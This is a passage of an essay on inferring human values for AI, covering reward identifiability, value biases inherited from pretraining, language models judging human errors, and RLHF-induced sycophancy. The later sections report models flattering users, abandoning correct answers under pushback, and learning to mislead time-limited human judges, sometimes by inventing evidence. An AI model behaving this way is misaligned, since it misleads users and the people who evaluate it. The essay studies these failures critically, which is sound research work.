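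In *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2024) proved general results of this kind for the three most common models of choice: perfect optimality, Boltzmann rationality, and a related model that gives people a bonus for varied behavior. The ambiguity causes no trouble if the system uses the learned reward function in the environment where it learned it. But the function is not guaranteed to keep producing good behavior if the consequences of actions or the weight on future rewards change.

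Skalse and Abate also found that a tiny error about either of these things can produce a badly wrong reward function. On their scale, where 1 is the largest possible distance between two reward functions, there is no guarantee that the inferred reward function will be less than 0.5 from the correct one. These are worst cases, and a typical error may do much less damage. But they also say that Hong and colleagues' reassuring bound assumes that a single reward function fits the data best, and that this is false in most real cases.

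In the bus example, a pretrained language model would strongly favor the ordinary reading of Maria, because people often write that they hate late buses. But that information comes from pretraining, not from her choices or raters' comparisons. When the comparisons don't settle a question, the answer may depend on which base model the developers started with.

### Love, freedom and the choice of base model

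*Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, published in January 2026, measured the differences between Llama-based and Gemma-based reward models. The researchers had ten leading reward models with public weights score every token in their vocabularies as an answer to each of 54 prompts, such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" Half the prompts were about good things and half about bad ones. The researchers then compared the ranks of words that psychologists associate with "agency", meaning the pursuit of individual goals, and "communion", meaning relationships with others.

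On the positive prompts, the Llama models ranked agency words such as "success" higher than the Gemma models did, and communion words such as "friends" lower. The pattern reversed on the negative prompts, as one would expect if the ranks reflect values. The differences were medium-sized (0.40 to 0.43 standard deviations). Among their ten top-scoring tokens, the Gemma models averaged five communion words and no agency words, while the Llama models averaged 3.67 communion words and 2.33 agency words.

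To trace the difference to its source, the researchers compared the language models underneath. If one model gives a word probability p and another gives it probability q, the word's score is

½ (p + q) × (log q − log p)

The second factor is positive when the second model favors the word. The first factor keeps the score near zero for words that neither model is likely to produce. With Gemma as the first model and Llama as the second, "Freedom" had the highest score of more than 85,000 tokens in the main comparison. "Love" had the second-lowest score, just above a piece of formatting code. "Freedom" scored higher than "Love" in all 21 pairings of the Gemma and Llama models tested, and the gap generally grew with model size.

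The researchers also trained their own reward models from small versions of Llama and Gemma, with identical data and settings. With about 77,000 preference pairs, the gap between the two narrowed over the first third of training and then stayed roughly constant. About 100,000 pairs closed most of it, but reward models built on Alibaba's Qwen still differed from both after that much training. A striking gap remained between another team's Llama and Gemma reward models after more than 630,000 pairs, perhaps because their training method deliberately preserved more of the base model.

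The evidence comes mostly from one-word answers, though earlier work found similar patterns in longer ones. It also doesn't show that either family of models is mistaken, since people value both love and freedom. The models agree on a good deal, and even the Llama models placed more communion words than agency words in their top ten. But they weight the two differently, which matters most for an AI that has to trade one off against the other.

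Other evidence concerns whose values a base model favors. Johnson et al. (2026), in *The ghost in the machine speaks with an American accent*, had a 2021 version of the GPT-3 base model summarize laws, speeches and philosophical works from several cultures. The model recast Australia's firearm policy as a threat to liberty, and German chancellor Angela Merkel's appeal for humanitarian treatment of migrants as a call for immigration control. It summarized Simone de Beauvoir's feminist criticism as dating advice that assumed fixed differences between the sexes. It altered documents from the United Nations and UNESCO less, perhaps because their drafters had already negotiated wording that many countries could accept.

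These summaries show an old model's default framing, but not that it was unable to represent Australian or German views, and later training may have reduced the problem. The pattern may not be confined to early models, though. The editorial in the IACAP/AISB proceedings describes Simon Münker's finding that language models tend to flatten differences between cultures' moral intuitions. Even if a better prompt would have produced a faithful summary, somebody would still have to know that the default one was unfaithful.

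### Watching one user

A chatbot could adjust to Maria herself by observing what she does. But *From Observation to Intervention* (Lucas Biechy and colleagues, October 2026) proves that, for one kind of bias, observing her will never reveal whether she has it.

Suppose Maria tries two remedies for poor sleep. The first works on 50% of nights and the second on 20%. Each evening she draws a random guess about each remedy's success rate from her current beliefs, takes the remedy with the higher guess, and updates her beliefs the next morning. (Statisticians call this rule Thompson sampling.) But she has a fixed perceptual bias. She registers a good night as good with probability u = 0.9, and a bad night as good with probability v = 0.3. If a remedy's true success rate is μ, the rate she perceives is

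ν = u × μ + v × (1 − μ)

- First remedy: 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.60
- Second remedy: 0.9 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.42

If an unbiased user's remedies really worked on 60% and 42% of nights, they would succeed exactly as often as Maria thinks hers do. If this user and Maria started with the same beliefs, they would be equally likely to make any given sequence of choices. An observer who saw only their choices could only guess which one was biased, however long the record. In simulations, standard classifiers and a small language model, Qwen3-4B, all scored about 50% on this task.

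With these figures Maria still leans toward the better remedy. The theorem also covers biases that reverse the order of the two remedies. If u is 0.3 and v is 0.8, she perceives success rates of 55% for the better remedy and 70% for the worse one. She will gradually come to favor the worse one, and her choices will look just like those of someone for whom it works better.

The theorem assumes an observer who sees only actions. People also tell chatbots a great deal about their experiences, but these reports may help less than they seem to. The proof shows that Maria and the unbiased user perceive the same results as well as make the same choices, so an honest diary of how each night seemed to her would not expose the bias. A device that independently measured her sleep could expose it, but the observer would have to assume that Maria wants what the device measures and not simply to feel rested,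 which is an assumption about her values.

Confirmation bias is easier to detect, at least when the observer can intervene. In the paper's model, the more confident a user is in an option, the more likely she is to perceive its failures as successes. The observer can test for this by making a favored option fail several times in a row and seeing whether the user keeps choosing it, since an unbiased user would soon give it up. In simulations, the observer needed 16 rounds to tell biased from unbiased users with 90% reliability when it could force the user's choices, and 27 when it could not. Whether an observer could identify confirmation bias without intervening is an open question.

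Such tests don't always work on a fixed bias. If Maria never mistook a bad night for a good one (v = 0), forced failures would reveal nothing. If v were 0.3, she would perceive about 30% of them as successes, which would distinguish her from an unbiased user. Biechy and colleagues did not work out how reliable the test would be, however. They note that 16 failures in a row would drive real users away, and they would prohibit fabricated results. They recommend low-stakes tests that users consent to, with verifiable counterevidence.

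Pretraining involves no such tests because the text already exists. A deployed chatbot could run them or ask Maria to keep better records. The theorem is therefore a stronger argument against learning values from logs of user behavior than against using language models in general.

### If people can do it

People are subject to the same theorems as machines, yet they infer one another's values well enough to choose presents, raise children and settle quarrels, so an objection that implies they can't must be mistaken. Armstrong and Mindermann concluded that people must share normative assumptions. If a language model has learned those assumptions, it may need nothing more to infer human values.

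This reply defeats the broad claim that a system trained on human behavior cannot infer values. The proof rules out inference without assumptions, but it doesn't rule out a system that acquires assumptions from people and applies them to Maria. The choice of prompt or rater also matters little when all reasonable choices give the same answer, as when a doctor and a friend would both say that Maria would rather not be poisoned.

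The reply is weaker as a defense of ambitious value learning. Agreement between people shows that they share assumptions, not that the assumptions are correct. For centuries, for example, many people agreed that left-handedness in children was a bad habit. In daily life, people can often correct wrong guesses about what they want. A friend who gives Maria the wrong present can see that she is disappointed and choose better next year, and the friend doesn't have the power to rearrange her life based on the mistake. Human success at inferring values depends partly on these corrections, which an AI maximizing a fixed utility function would not have.

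People also do best with those who resemble them, in familiar situations. Base models differ from one another, and an early one had an American slant, which suggests that pretraining passes on several versions of the human prior that agree about easy cases but weigh competing goods differently. A shared prior may well be enough for an assistant that asks before acting and accepts correction. But to specify a utility function that is safe to maximize, someone would still have to choose among the versions, and the text they all come from does not determine which one to choose.

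## Can language models tell human errors from human values?

If Armstrong is right, a language model should be able to read about a choice and judge whether it was a mistake. A skeptic would expect this to work only where people already agree on what counts as a mistake and have written it down. Researchers have begun to test this, and the results depend on the kind of mistake.

Some mistakes can be recognized without knowing what a person values, because they break a rule of logic or probability. In the Linda problem, devised by the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, people read that Linda is 31, outspoken, studied philosophy and cared deeply about discrimination as a student. Most then think she is more likely to be a bank teller and a feminist than to be a bank teller. That is impossible, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller.

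People disagree about whether impatience and loyalty to one's own group are mistakes at all. Someone who hires her cousin over a stranger who is slightly better for the job may be biased, or she may think she owes more to her family.

### Giving suspect ratings less weight

In May 2026 Tiffany Horter and three colleagues used a language model as a mistake model for RLHF. Their paper, *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, replaces the usual fixed β with one that varies from rating to rating. The language model acts as a judge. It looks at the response a rater preferred and estimates D, the probability that the preference reflects a cognitive bias. Then

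β = logistic(k × (θ − D))

where logistic(x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−x)). The threshold θ is the value of D at which β falls to one half, and k controls how sharply it falls. In the larger of two experiments, k was 30 and θ was 0.40. A preference with D = 0.3 therefore gets a β of logistic(3), or about 0.95, and one with D = 0.5 gets logistic(−3), or about 0.05. At the start of training, when the reward model scores both responses equally, the first preference moves the scores about twenty times as much as the second.

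The smaller dataset, BRU, has 205 multiple-choice questions about eight biases, including the conjunction fallacy behind the Linda problem. The larger one, CogBias, has about 29,000 cases covering 29 biases. Horter and colleagues reduced each question to two answers, one sound and one biased. They then simulated the raters' labels, with three for the biased answer and one for the sound answer on each question.

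For a single question, the sound answer scores higher only if its label has more than three times the β of each biased label. D values of 0.3 and 0.5 easily meet this condition. Values of 0.38 and 0.42 don't, because they give β of about 0.65 and 0.35, so the judge has to separate the two answers fairly clearly.

The researchers trained a small language model, Mistral 7B, against the resulting reward models and counted how often it gave the sound answer:

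| Training | CogBias | BRU |
|---|---|---|
| None beyond the base model | 42.4% | About 41% |
| Biased labels, fixed β | Under 2% | 9–10% |
| Biased labels, β set by the judge | 67.6% | 49.2% |

With a fixed β, the model learned to give the majority's answer almost every time. A lower fixed value didn't help, since that mostly rescales the scores. With the judge, the model did better than if it had never seen the biased labels, although the improvement on BRU, tested with only 21 questions, was not statistically significant. A second model, Qwen3-8B, improved from 45.8% to 60.0% on CogBias. Performance on a separate truthfulness test hardly changed.

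The judge had to consider the rater's answer as well as the question. When Horter and colleagues based β only on whether a question was likely to provoke a bias, accuracy on BRU fell back to 9.4%. A rater who gets the Linda problem right provides useful evidence, and discounting every answer to that problem loses it.

Lowering β reduces the influence of a suspect rating, but it doesn't reveal what the rater would have preferred without the bias. The method relies on some raters getting the answer right. Accuracy on CogBias was 82.7% with equal numbers of sound and biased labels, but 53.5% with five biased labels for each sound one. If all the raters shared a mistake, the method would have no correct labels to learn from.

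### The need for an answer key

The experiment shows that a language model can apply knowledge of psychology to clean up training data. It is weaker evidence that a model can distinguish errors from values, because the researchers knew the sound answers in advance and used them to create the biased labels and measure success. On CogBias, they also used them to choose k and θ, by checking which settings best separated sound from biased answers on held-out questions. No human rater took part, so the experiment doesn't show how the judge would handle people whose reasons are mixed or unclear.

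For some biases, the judge for CogBias, an instruction-tuned version of Mistral 7B, consistently rated the sound answer as the more biased one. The researchers used 20 labeled examples of each bias to find these cases and reverse the scores. That is only about 580 labels in all, but they supply the information that the judge was meant to provide. Without this correction, the judge swaps errors and values, much like the reversed pair (−p, −R) in the 2018 proof.

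After this correction, the judge picked out the biased answer 82.2% of the time. Compared with training at a fixed β, results improved by over 80 percentage points on each of the 21 biases where the judge was more than 85% accurate, but by at most one point on the four where it was below 55%.

A more capable judge may not need the correction. OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.2 Thinking, which the researchers used for BRU, was 98% accurate without it and above 93% on each of the eight biases. So the wrong signs may be a weakness of small models. But better models would still need an answer key, since without one nobody could tell that a judge had a sign wrong. Maria's cake could not be one of the 20 examples, because it has no agreed answer.

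### Predicting people who are not rational

A mistake model also has to capture how often people err and by how much. In *Large Language Models Assume People Are More Rational Than We Really Are*, Liu, Geng and colleagues (2025) tested this with 9,831 choices between gambles, such as $5 for certain or an even chance of $10. Human participants had already faced the same choices. The researchers' standard of rationality was expected value, the sum of each payoff multiplied by its probability.

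When GPT-4o reasoned step by step about what a person would choose, its predictions had a correlation of 0.94 with the expected-value rule. People's actual choices had a correlation of only 0.48 with that rule and 0.61 with GPT-4o's predictions. The four other models tested also predicted more rational choices than people made. Without step-by-step reasoning, predictions were noisier, and GPT-4 Turbo's sometimes seemed not to depend on the probabilities. When the researchers asked GPT-4o to predict monkeys' choices instead, its predictions were closer to what the humans had chosen.

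A second experiment tested how the models infer preferences from choices. The models read descriptions of 47 choices between sets of candies and ranked them by how strongly each suggested that the person liked one particular candy. For example, taking that candy over two others is stronger evidence than taking it when it is the only option. GPT-4o's ranking had a correlation of 0.97 with people's ranking. People's ranking had a correlation of 0.98 with the ranking predicted by a theory that assumes the chooser is almost perfectly rational. When electric shocks replaced the candies, people's ranking matched the theory's less closely, and GPT-4o's ranking stayed closer to people's than to the theory's.

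These results support Armstrong's claim that language models absorb the assumptions people use to interpret one another. But people overestimate each other's rationality, and the models seem to have absorbed that tendency too. An observer who does this will mistake too many errors for preferences, as happens when the assumed β is too high.

The mistake would also harm Mindermann's method of working backward from predicted behavior to goals. In the earlier example, the model predicted that someone who wants to eat healthily would have cake on 40% of nights. If it predicted only 10%, the probability that Maria has this goal would drop from 69% to 36%, and the model would infer that she just wants whatever tastes best.

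Expected value is a debatable standard, however. If Maria takes a guaranteed $5 over a 50% chance of $11, she may simply dislike risk. The gambling experiment therefore shows that the models predicted people poorly, whether or not those people were making mistakes. Liu and colleagues did not ask people to predict the same choices, so they could not say whether the models did worse than a person would.

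Other evidence suggests that models predict the direction of human responses better than their size. In *Large language models can predict results social science experiments*, GPT-4 simulated the participants in 70 American survey experiments, covering 469 effects. Its predictions were about as accurate as pooled human forecasts, and they remained accurate for studies that were unpublished at its training cutoff. But it systematically overestimated the size of the effects. *Predicting Effects, Missing Distributions* (2025) found that models in business experiments reproduced human biases such as overreacting to random changes, though on average their decisions were closer to optimal than people's.

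The strength of a bias matters for inferring values. An observer who knows that people procrastinate, but not how strongly, can still badly misjudge how much Alice, in Steinhardt and Evans's example, cares about finishing her paper.

### What newer models choose

Studies of newer models have mostly examined the models' own choices rather than their predictions about people. Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2026), in *Mind the (DH) Gap!*, gave 20 models and 360 people the same gambles. The choices of the leading models trained to reason, including GPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, correlated between 0.86 and 1 with a rule that always maximizes expected payoff. People's choices correlated only 0.14 with the rule, partly because the researchers had picked gambles on which people tend to depart from it. No leading model's choices correlated above 0.42 with people's. Comparisons between versions of the same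 open models suggested that training in mathematical reasoning caused most of the difference.

*The psychophysics of affect in large language models* (2026) reports a similar pattern. GPT-5.2 took a gamble 99% of the time when the gamble's expected value was higher than the safe option's, and 3% of the time when it was lower. When the two were equal, it gambled only 28% of the time, so it still showed some caution.

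Given these studies, it is risky to use a model's own choices as a guide to what people would want if they made no errors. A model that treats maximizing expected value as correct could class ordinary caution as a bias. The studies don't show that newer models mispredict people's choices, because a model can choose by expected value and still correctly predict that people don't.

### Centaur

If text alone gives models too flattering a picture of people, records of how people behave might correct it. In *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025) trained Meta's Llama 3.1 70B on more than 10 million choices that about 60,000 people had made in 160 psychology experiments, and called the result Centaur.

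They held out a tenth of the participants for testing and measured how much probability each model gave to those people's choices. The geometric mean was about 64% for Centaur, compared with 56% for Llama without the extra training and 57% for specialized psychological models. Centaur also did better than Llama on kinds of experiment missing from its training data, including a test of logical reasoning. Pretraining evidently left out much about how people choose, and behavioral data supplied some of it.

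Critics doubt that Centaur learned how people think. Liu and Ding (2025), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, tested it on four tasks after deleting the instructions or replacing them with an order to always give the same response. Centaur still predicted people's choices better than the specialized models, which suggests that it relied partly on patterns in the sequence of responses. But its predictions got worse, so it also used the instructions. Chris Burr of the Alan Turing Institute, an outside researcher, told Live Science that four tasks do not refute the broader program but shift the burden of proof.

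*Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* (Namazova, Brondetta et al., 2025) found that Centaur is much better at predicting a person's next choice than at behaving like a person. In one task, the better of two options becomes the worse one halfway through, and people switch after a few trials. When Centaur had to continue from its own choices instead of a person's, it switched only weakly, and in some runs it kept choosing the same option to the end. The paper also found that Centaur's choices differed substantially from people's in a task that measures how much people explore, where Binz and colleagues had reported humanlike behavior.

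A model that relies on shortcuts may fail in unfamiliar situations, where an account of human error would be most useful for learning values. But even a perfect Centaur would only predict what people choose in laboratory experiments, like a limited version of Christiano's lookup table, without showing which choices are mistakes. Researchers can still identify mistakes in many of these experiments because they told participants to earn as many points as possible, but nobody sets people a goal like that outside the laboratory.

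### Biases in the models themselves

A model that shares people's biases might overlook them, but research on whether models share them is mixed. In *(Ir)rationality and Cognitive Biases in Large Language Models*, Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi (2024) gave seven models twelve classic problems, including the Linda problem, ten times each. GPT-4 answered correctly with sound reasoning 69% of the time and made the typical human error only 4% of the time. Across the models, most wrong answers differed from the ones people usually give, and some came from faulty arithmetic or from reasoning that contradicted the final answer.

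*Behavioral Economics of AI* (Bini, Jin, and coauthors, 2026) found that the pattern depends on the type of question. Large advanced models often answered rationally on questions about beliefs, which have correct answers, but on questions about preferences, larger and more advanced models gave more humanlike answers. The advanced models in the study were of the GPT-4 generation, which predates the reasoning models that Ge and colleagues found to be very close to expected value.

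Recent models still make humanlike choices. Sun, Shleifer and Belinkov (2026), in *Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?*, had 12 models, including GPT 5.4, choose between standard and premium versions of everyday products. The average model was more than twice as likely to pick the premium version when the prompt suggested pleasure as when it suggested practicality. Describing the purchase as a small treat had the largest effect. Neither larger models nor step-by-step reasoning reliably reduced these effects.

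The resemblance to people was partly superficial. Sun and colleagues tested the theory that people who think of a purchase as a treat care more about quality and less about price. Only 26% of the combinations of model and prompt showed both changes. *LLM Agents Display Human Biases but Exhibit Distinct Learning Patterns* (2025) similarly reports that when models learned from experience, their overall choices looked human but came from a strong tendency to follow the latest result. Such a model could imitate human errors in familiar settings but diverge from people in new ones.

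A model can also recognize a bias that it shares. In Horter and colleagues' experiment, the base version of Mistral 7B gave the sound answer on CogBias only 42% of the time, but the instruction-tuned version, with its signs corrected, was a useful judge. Similarly, many people who get the Linda problem wrong can see why once someone explains it.

### Impatience and loyalty

The models in the shopping experiment may not have made a mistake. Sun and colleagues designed the prompts not to change what a product was worth to the buyer, but someone who buys expensive jam after a hard week may enjoy it more because it is a treat.

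Existing tests usually settle such questions by definition. *Rationality Check! Benchmarking the Rationality of Large Language Models* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2025) includes patience, attitudes to risk and dislike of losses in its measures of rationality. It also uses the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each of two players does better by betraying the other, though both do better if neither betrays than if both do. In the one-round version, the benchmark measures rationality by how often players betray each other. A player who stays loyal because she cares about her partner would get a low score, even if she did exactly what she wanted. A high score on such a test shows agreement with the researchers' standard, which may not be the player's own.

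Horter and colleagues acknowledged that letting a language model overrule people's stated preferences can be paternalistic, but replied that they do so only where long-running experiments have shown that people choose less rationally. This defense is good for the Linda problem but weaker for impatience. Experiments can show that people reverse their plans, but they can't show which choice reflects what a person values, as when Evans's guest leaves the cleaning for a party. Horter and colleagues also removed stereotyping from CogBias because they considered it a social bias rather than a cognitive one, so their results don't cover one of the tendencies closest to group loyalty.

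These experiments are therefore good evidence that language models can recognize human mistakes that break a rule and biases that textbooks have already classified. None of them tests whether a model can tell which of a particular person's impatient choices were lapses.

### An experiment that could settle it

Such a test would need people who made the same choice for different reasons. Suppose Maria and a colleague each choose $100 today over $130 in six months. Maria spends it on things she soon forgets and wishes she had waited. Her colleague takes his mother out to dinner while she is still well enough to enjoy it, and would do the same again. A rule that treats impatience as an error would correctly classify Maria's choice as a mistake, but would misclassify her colleague's.

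Researchers could collect many real decisions of this kind, about money, family, health and loyalty to a group, along with what each person said about her life beforehand. A language model would judge whether each decision was an error or expressed the person's values, and the researchers would seal its answers. Weeks later, and again after a year, the participants would hear the best arguments on both sides and give their own verdicts. To reduce the chance that participants were merely persuaded, the researchers would vary the order of the arguments and count a verdict only if it stayed the same.

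The model would have to beat the textbook rule that impatient choices are errors. If people later regretted 60% of those choices, the rule would be right 60% of the time without using any information about the people involved. The model should also be compared with strangers and close friends who read the same descriptions. If it did as well as the friends, including on kinds of decision it had no labeled examples of, that would be strong evidence for Armstrong's view. If it did no better than the textbook rule, the skeptics would have good reason to say that it had only learned how psychologists classify behavior.

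The experiment would still rest on the normative assumption that a person's settled verdict on her own choice is right. Someone who thinks people can be permanently wrong about their own values would not accept the result. Armstrong and Mindermann's proof shows that any experiment would need some assumption of this kind, but this one is easy to state, and the participants could say whether they accept it.

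## Sycophancy as a failure to model rater error

Some of the rater mistakes that RLHF treats as random noise are systematic. For example, raters tend to favor replies that agree with the user, so a model trained on their ratings can become sycophantic, telling people what they want to hear at the expense of accuracy or their interests. The 2018 essays described this problem in theory, and it has since appeared in products with hundreds of millions of users.

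### From biased ratings to a biased model

Suppose Maria tells a chatbot that antibiotics will clear up her cold. One possible reply agrees with her, and another explains that colds are viral and antibiotics won't help. The agreeable reply is worse for her by 0.5 points, but raters favor agreement by 1.2 points whatever its merits. They therefore choose as if the agreeable reply were better by 0.7. With β = 1, the Boltzmann formula gives

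P(agreeable reply chosen) = exp(0.7) / (exp(0.7) + 1) ≈ 67%

Without the bias, they would choose it 38% of the time.

A reward model fitted to these choices has no term for the bias. It can match the 67% only by scoring the agreeable reply 0.7 higher, when it should score it 0.5 lower. More data narrows the confidence interval around the wrong value. The 95% interval for the difference runs from about 0.28 to 1.12 after 100 comparisons, and from 0.66 to 0.74 after 10,000. Changing β doesn't help, since it only rescales the scores.

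The mistake can't be detected from the ratings alone, because unbiased raters would also choose the agreeable reply 67% of the time if it really were better by 0.7. The ratings determine only the sum of quality and bias, much as Maria's meals determine only the combination of what she values and how she chooses. Hiring more raters doesn't help if they share the bias. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) points out that raters who work under the same conditions may make the same errors, and that checking whether raters agree will not remove those errors.

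Training a language model against the faulty scores then spreads the error. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, analyzed this step using the ideal solution of RLHF, in which

new probability ∝ old probability × exp(w × score)

The number w measures how hard training pushes toward high scores. If the chatbot originally agreed with Maria's mistake 30% of the time, training changes that as follows:

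| Strength of training (w) | Agrees, with the fitted difference (+0.7) | Agrees, with the correct difference (−0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30% | 30% |
| 1 | 46% | 21% |
| 3 | 78% | 9% |
| 5 | 93% | 3% |

If a model almost never gave replies that agreed with the mistake before training, training would change it much less, because there would be few such replies to reinforce.

Real prompts have many possible replies, and a reward model can favor correction among them even when raters usually choose agreement. Shapira and colleagues proved that, if the Bradley–Terry formula fits the ratings, the model's average preference depends on the average log-odds of raters choosing agreement over correction. Suppose raters choose the agreeable reply 60% of the time in nine pairs out of ten, but only 1% of the time in the tenth, where the agreement is flagrantly wrong. The log-odds are about 0.41 in each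 of the nine pairs and −4.6 in the tenth, which averages to −0.09, so the reward model will favor correction on average.

### What raters reward

The early evidence that real ratings contain such a bias comes from Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*. They showed that five assistants from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta were sycophantic. Claude 1.3, for example, wrongly admitted mistakes on 98% of questions when a user challenged its answers. To look for a cause, they had GPT-4 label 15,000 pairs of responses from Anthropic's preference data for 23 features, such as which response was more truthful, and used those features to predict which response the raters had chosen. Matching the user's beliefs was one of the most predictive features, though truthfulness also made a response more likely to be chosen.

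The bias was modest. No single feature changed a response's probability of being chosen by more than about six percentage points. In the formula above, a shift from 50% to 56% corresponds to a bias of about 0.24, far less than Maria's 1.2. A bias this small reverses a rating only when raters see little difference in quality, which is likely when they can't tell which response is correct.

Sharma and colleagues tested such cases with 266 common misconceptions. The reward model used to train Claude 2 scored a persuasive sycophantic response above a bare correction 95% of the time. A correction that explained the error usually scored higher than the sycophantic response, but for the hardest misconceptions it scored lower 45% of the time. Crowdworkers without internet access also picked the explained corrections less reliably as the misconceptions got harder. The researchers made the test deliberately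 demanding by selecting each sycophantic response as the best of 4,096 attempts.

Shapira and colleagues found a similar pattern in public reward models. For each prompt containing a user's mistake, they generated 64 responses that agreed with the mistake and 64 that corrected it. On roughly 30–40% of prompts, the agreeing responses had the higher average score. When a reward model chose the best of a growing number of candidate responses, sycophancy rose on those prompts and fell on the others, as the scores predicted. Optimizing for these scores would therefore tend to reduce sycophancy on most prompts.

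Raters' errors can also grow during training. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained small language models to answer questions about long passages and to write programs. They paid 45 people to judge the results, with bonuses for judging correctly. After RLHF, people approved of the models' output 6 to 14 percentage points more often, but the output was hardly more correct. On the questions, the share of wrong answers that people accepted rose from 41.0% to 65.1% with a reward model built for the task, and from 46.7% to 70.2% with one trained on general preferences. The share of incorrect programs that people accepted rose by 18.3 percentage points.

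The trained models had become better at defending wrong answers, sometimes by inventing evidence. Their programs were harder to read and more likely to pass the simple tests that the judges wrote. In Maria's example the bias stayed at 1.2, but here training pushed the models toward the outputs that people most often misjudged. The judges had only three minutes for a passage of about 5,000 tokens and ten for a program, however, and people with more time might have caught more errors. The programming result also follows partly from the training setup, which rewarded programs for passing two simple tests that the researchers used as a stand-in for human judgment.

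### The GPT-4o update

On April 25, 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, a ChatGPT model. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI began to withdraw it three days later. In a short first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company said it had relied too much on short-term feedback.

A fuller account, OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), explains that the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, among other changes. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believed that together they had weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

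Thumbs-up ratings differ from those of hired raters because the person who rates the reply also wrote the prompt. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that this makes the bias stronger, since users with a mistaken belief will tend to prefer replies that agree with it. The GPT-4o episode is consistent with the conjecture but doesn't test it, because OpenAI changed several things at once and called its explanation an early assessment.

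The review before release had much the same weakness as the training. Automated evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update liked it. Some expert testers said the model's behavior felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and released the update because of the users' response. A trial that measures users' approval will not detect the problem if the problem is that users approve of the wrong replies.

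### Advice about conflicts

Advice about a quarrel usually can't be checked against a fact. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) found in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* that 11 leading models affirmed users' actions about 50% more often than people did. One test used 2,000 posts from a Reddit community where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. The community had voted against the writer in every post, but the models affirmed the writer's behavior in 51% of them on average.

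Cheng and colleagues then ran two experiments. In the first, 804 participants imagined themselves in a conflict and read either a sycophantic reply or one that agreed with the community's verdict. In the second, 800 participants discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot for eight rounds. The sycophantic replies increased people's conviction that they were in the right by 62% in the first experiment and 25% in the second. They also reduced people's willingness to apologize or otherwise repair the relationship by 28% and 10%.

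In both experiments, participants rated the sycophantic replies about 9% higher in quality. They also trusted the sycophantic model more and were more willing to use it again. A developer who trained a model on these ratings would reward the replies that made people less willing to reconcile.

Judging whether the participants were mistaken requires a standard other than their own ratings. Cheng and colleagues used the community's vote, which they acknowledge probably reflects American norms. Using the vote as the standard is a normative assumption in Armstrong's sense. This assumption is reasonable for flagrant bad behavior, but a writer who lost a close vote might still have been right.

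### How current models respond to disagreement

Rater bias doesn't explain all sycophancy. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) compared 13 versions of open models, from base models to finished assistants. Every base model already shifted toward an answer that someone in the prompt had suggested, and shifted further for a professor than for an unreliable stranger. But when the user asked "Are you sure?" without giving a reason, the trained assistants gave up their answers more often than the base models, which mostly kept theirs.

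This second behavior appeared after instruction tuning, before any training on preferences. Later preference training reduced it in the Tülu 3 models and increased it in the OLMo 2 models. The people or models that wrote the instruction-tuning examples may have had a similar bias toward agreement, but Yao and colleagues could not identify which part of instruction tuning caused the behavior. Their main experiments used models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, far smaller than leading models.

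In *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, Huang and Zhang (2026) tested 11 commercial models on 240 short moral stories. After a model judged a story, a user disagreed, and Huang and Zhang compared the result with the same conversation without the user's line. When the user stated the opposite opinion fairly confidently, GPT-5-mini changed its verdict 38.1 percentage points more often than without that line, and Claude Sonnet 5 did so 25.5 points more often. Claude Opus 5's rate did not change.

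The models ranked very differently under a mild challenge that didn't state an opinion, which moved GPT-5-mini and Sonnet 5 by less than five points but Claude Haiku 4.5 by 21.7. Averages also hid large effects on difficult cases. On the ten stories where Sonnet 5's own answers were most divided, the stated opinion changed its verdict 91.7 points more often.

A model that changes its answer is sometimes correcting a mistake. Huang and Zhang also gave some of the models arithmetic problems, where they could check whether each change was an improvement. After a user disagreed, Claude Sonnet 4.6 often redid the calculation, and it abandoned wrong answers far more often than right ones. Haiku 4.5 usually changed its answer without showing any work, and when the user stated an opinion, it abandoned right answers more often than wrong ones. Measuring only how often a model changes its answer would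 count both behaviors as sycophancy.

### Remedies

Changing the instructions is one way to get better judgments. When Sharma and colleagues placed a request for truthful answers before each conversation that the Claude 2 reward model scored, the model selected less sycophantic responses. Its parameters had not changed, so it must already have contained some information about which responses were true. But on the hardest misconceptions, about 75% of the responses that the original reward model picked were sycophantic, compared with about 25% for an ideal judge, and the new instructions closed only part of this gap.

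Better conditions for human raters are not always enough. One of the reward models in Wen and colleagues' study learned from people who were told to do their best without a time limit. Training a language model against that reward model still made its wrong answers more convincing to judges who had only three minutes.

Developers can also write down principles for how a model should behave. OpenAI's Model Spec explicitly discouraged sycophancy at the time of the GPT-4o update, but none of the company's pre-release tests checked for it. OpenAI later said it would add such tests and treat problems with a model's behavior as a reason to block a launch. Written principles that identify sycophancy as an error reduce it only if developers apply them in training and testing.

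Replacing human raters with AI raters can make sycophancy worse. Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, rewrote responses to exaggerate one of five features: length, list formatting, jargon, vagueness or sycophancy. They then asked people and models to choose between the versions. People chose the sycophantic version about half the time, while three leading models acting as raters chose it about 75–85% of the time. Four conventional reward models, trained on public preference data, were closer to people on sycophancy but clearly preferred jargon and vagueness.

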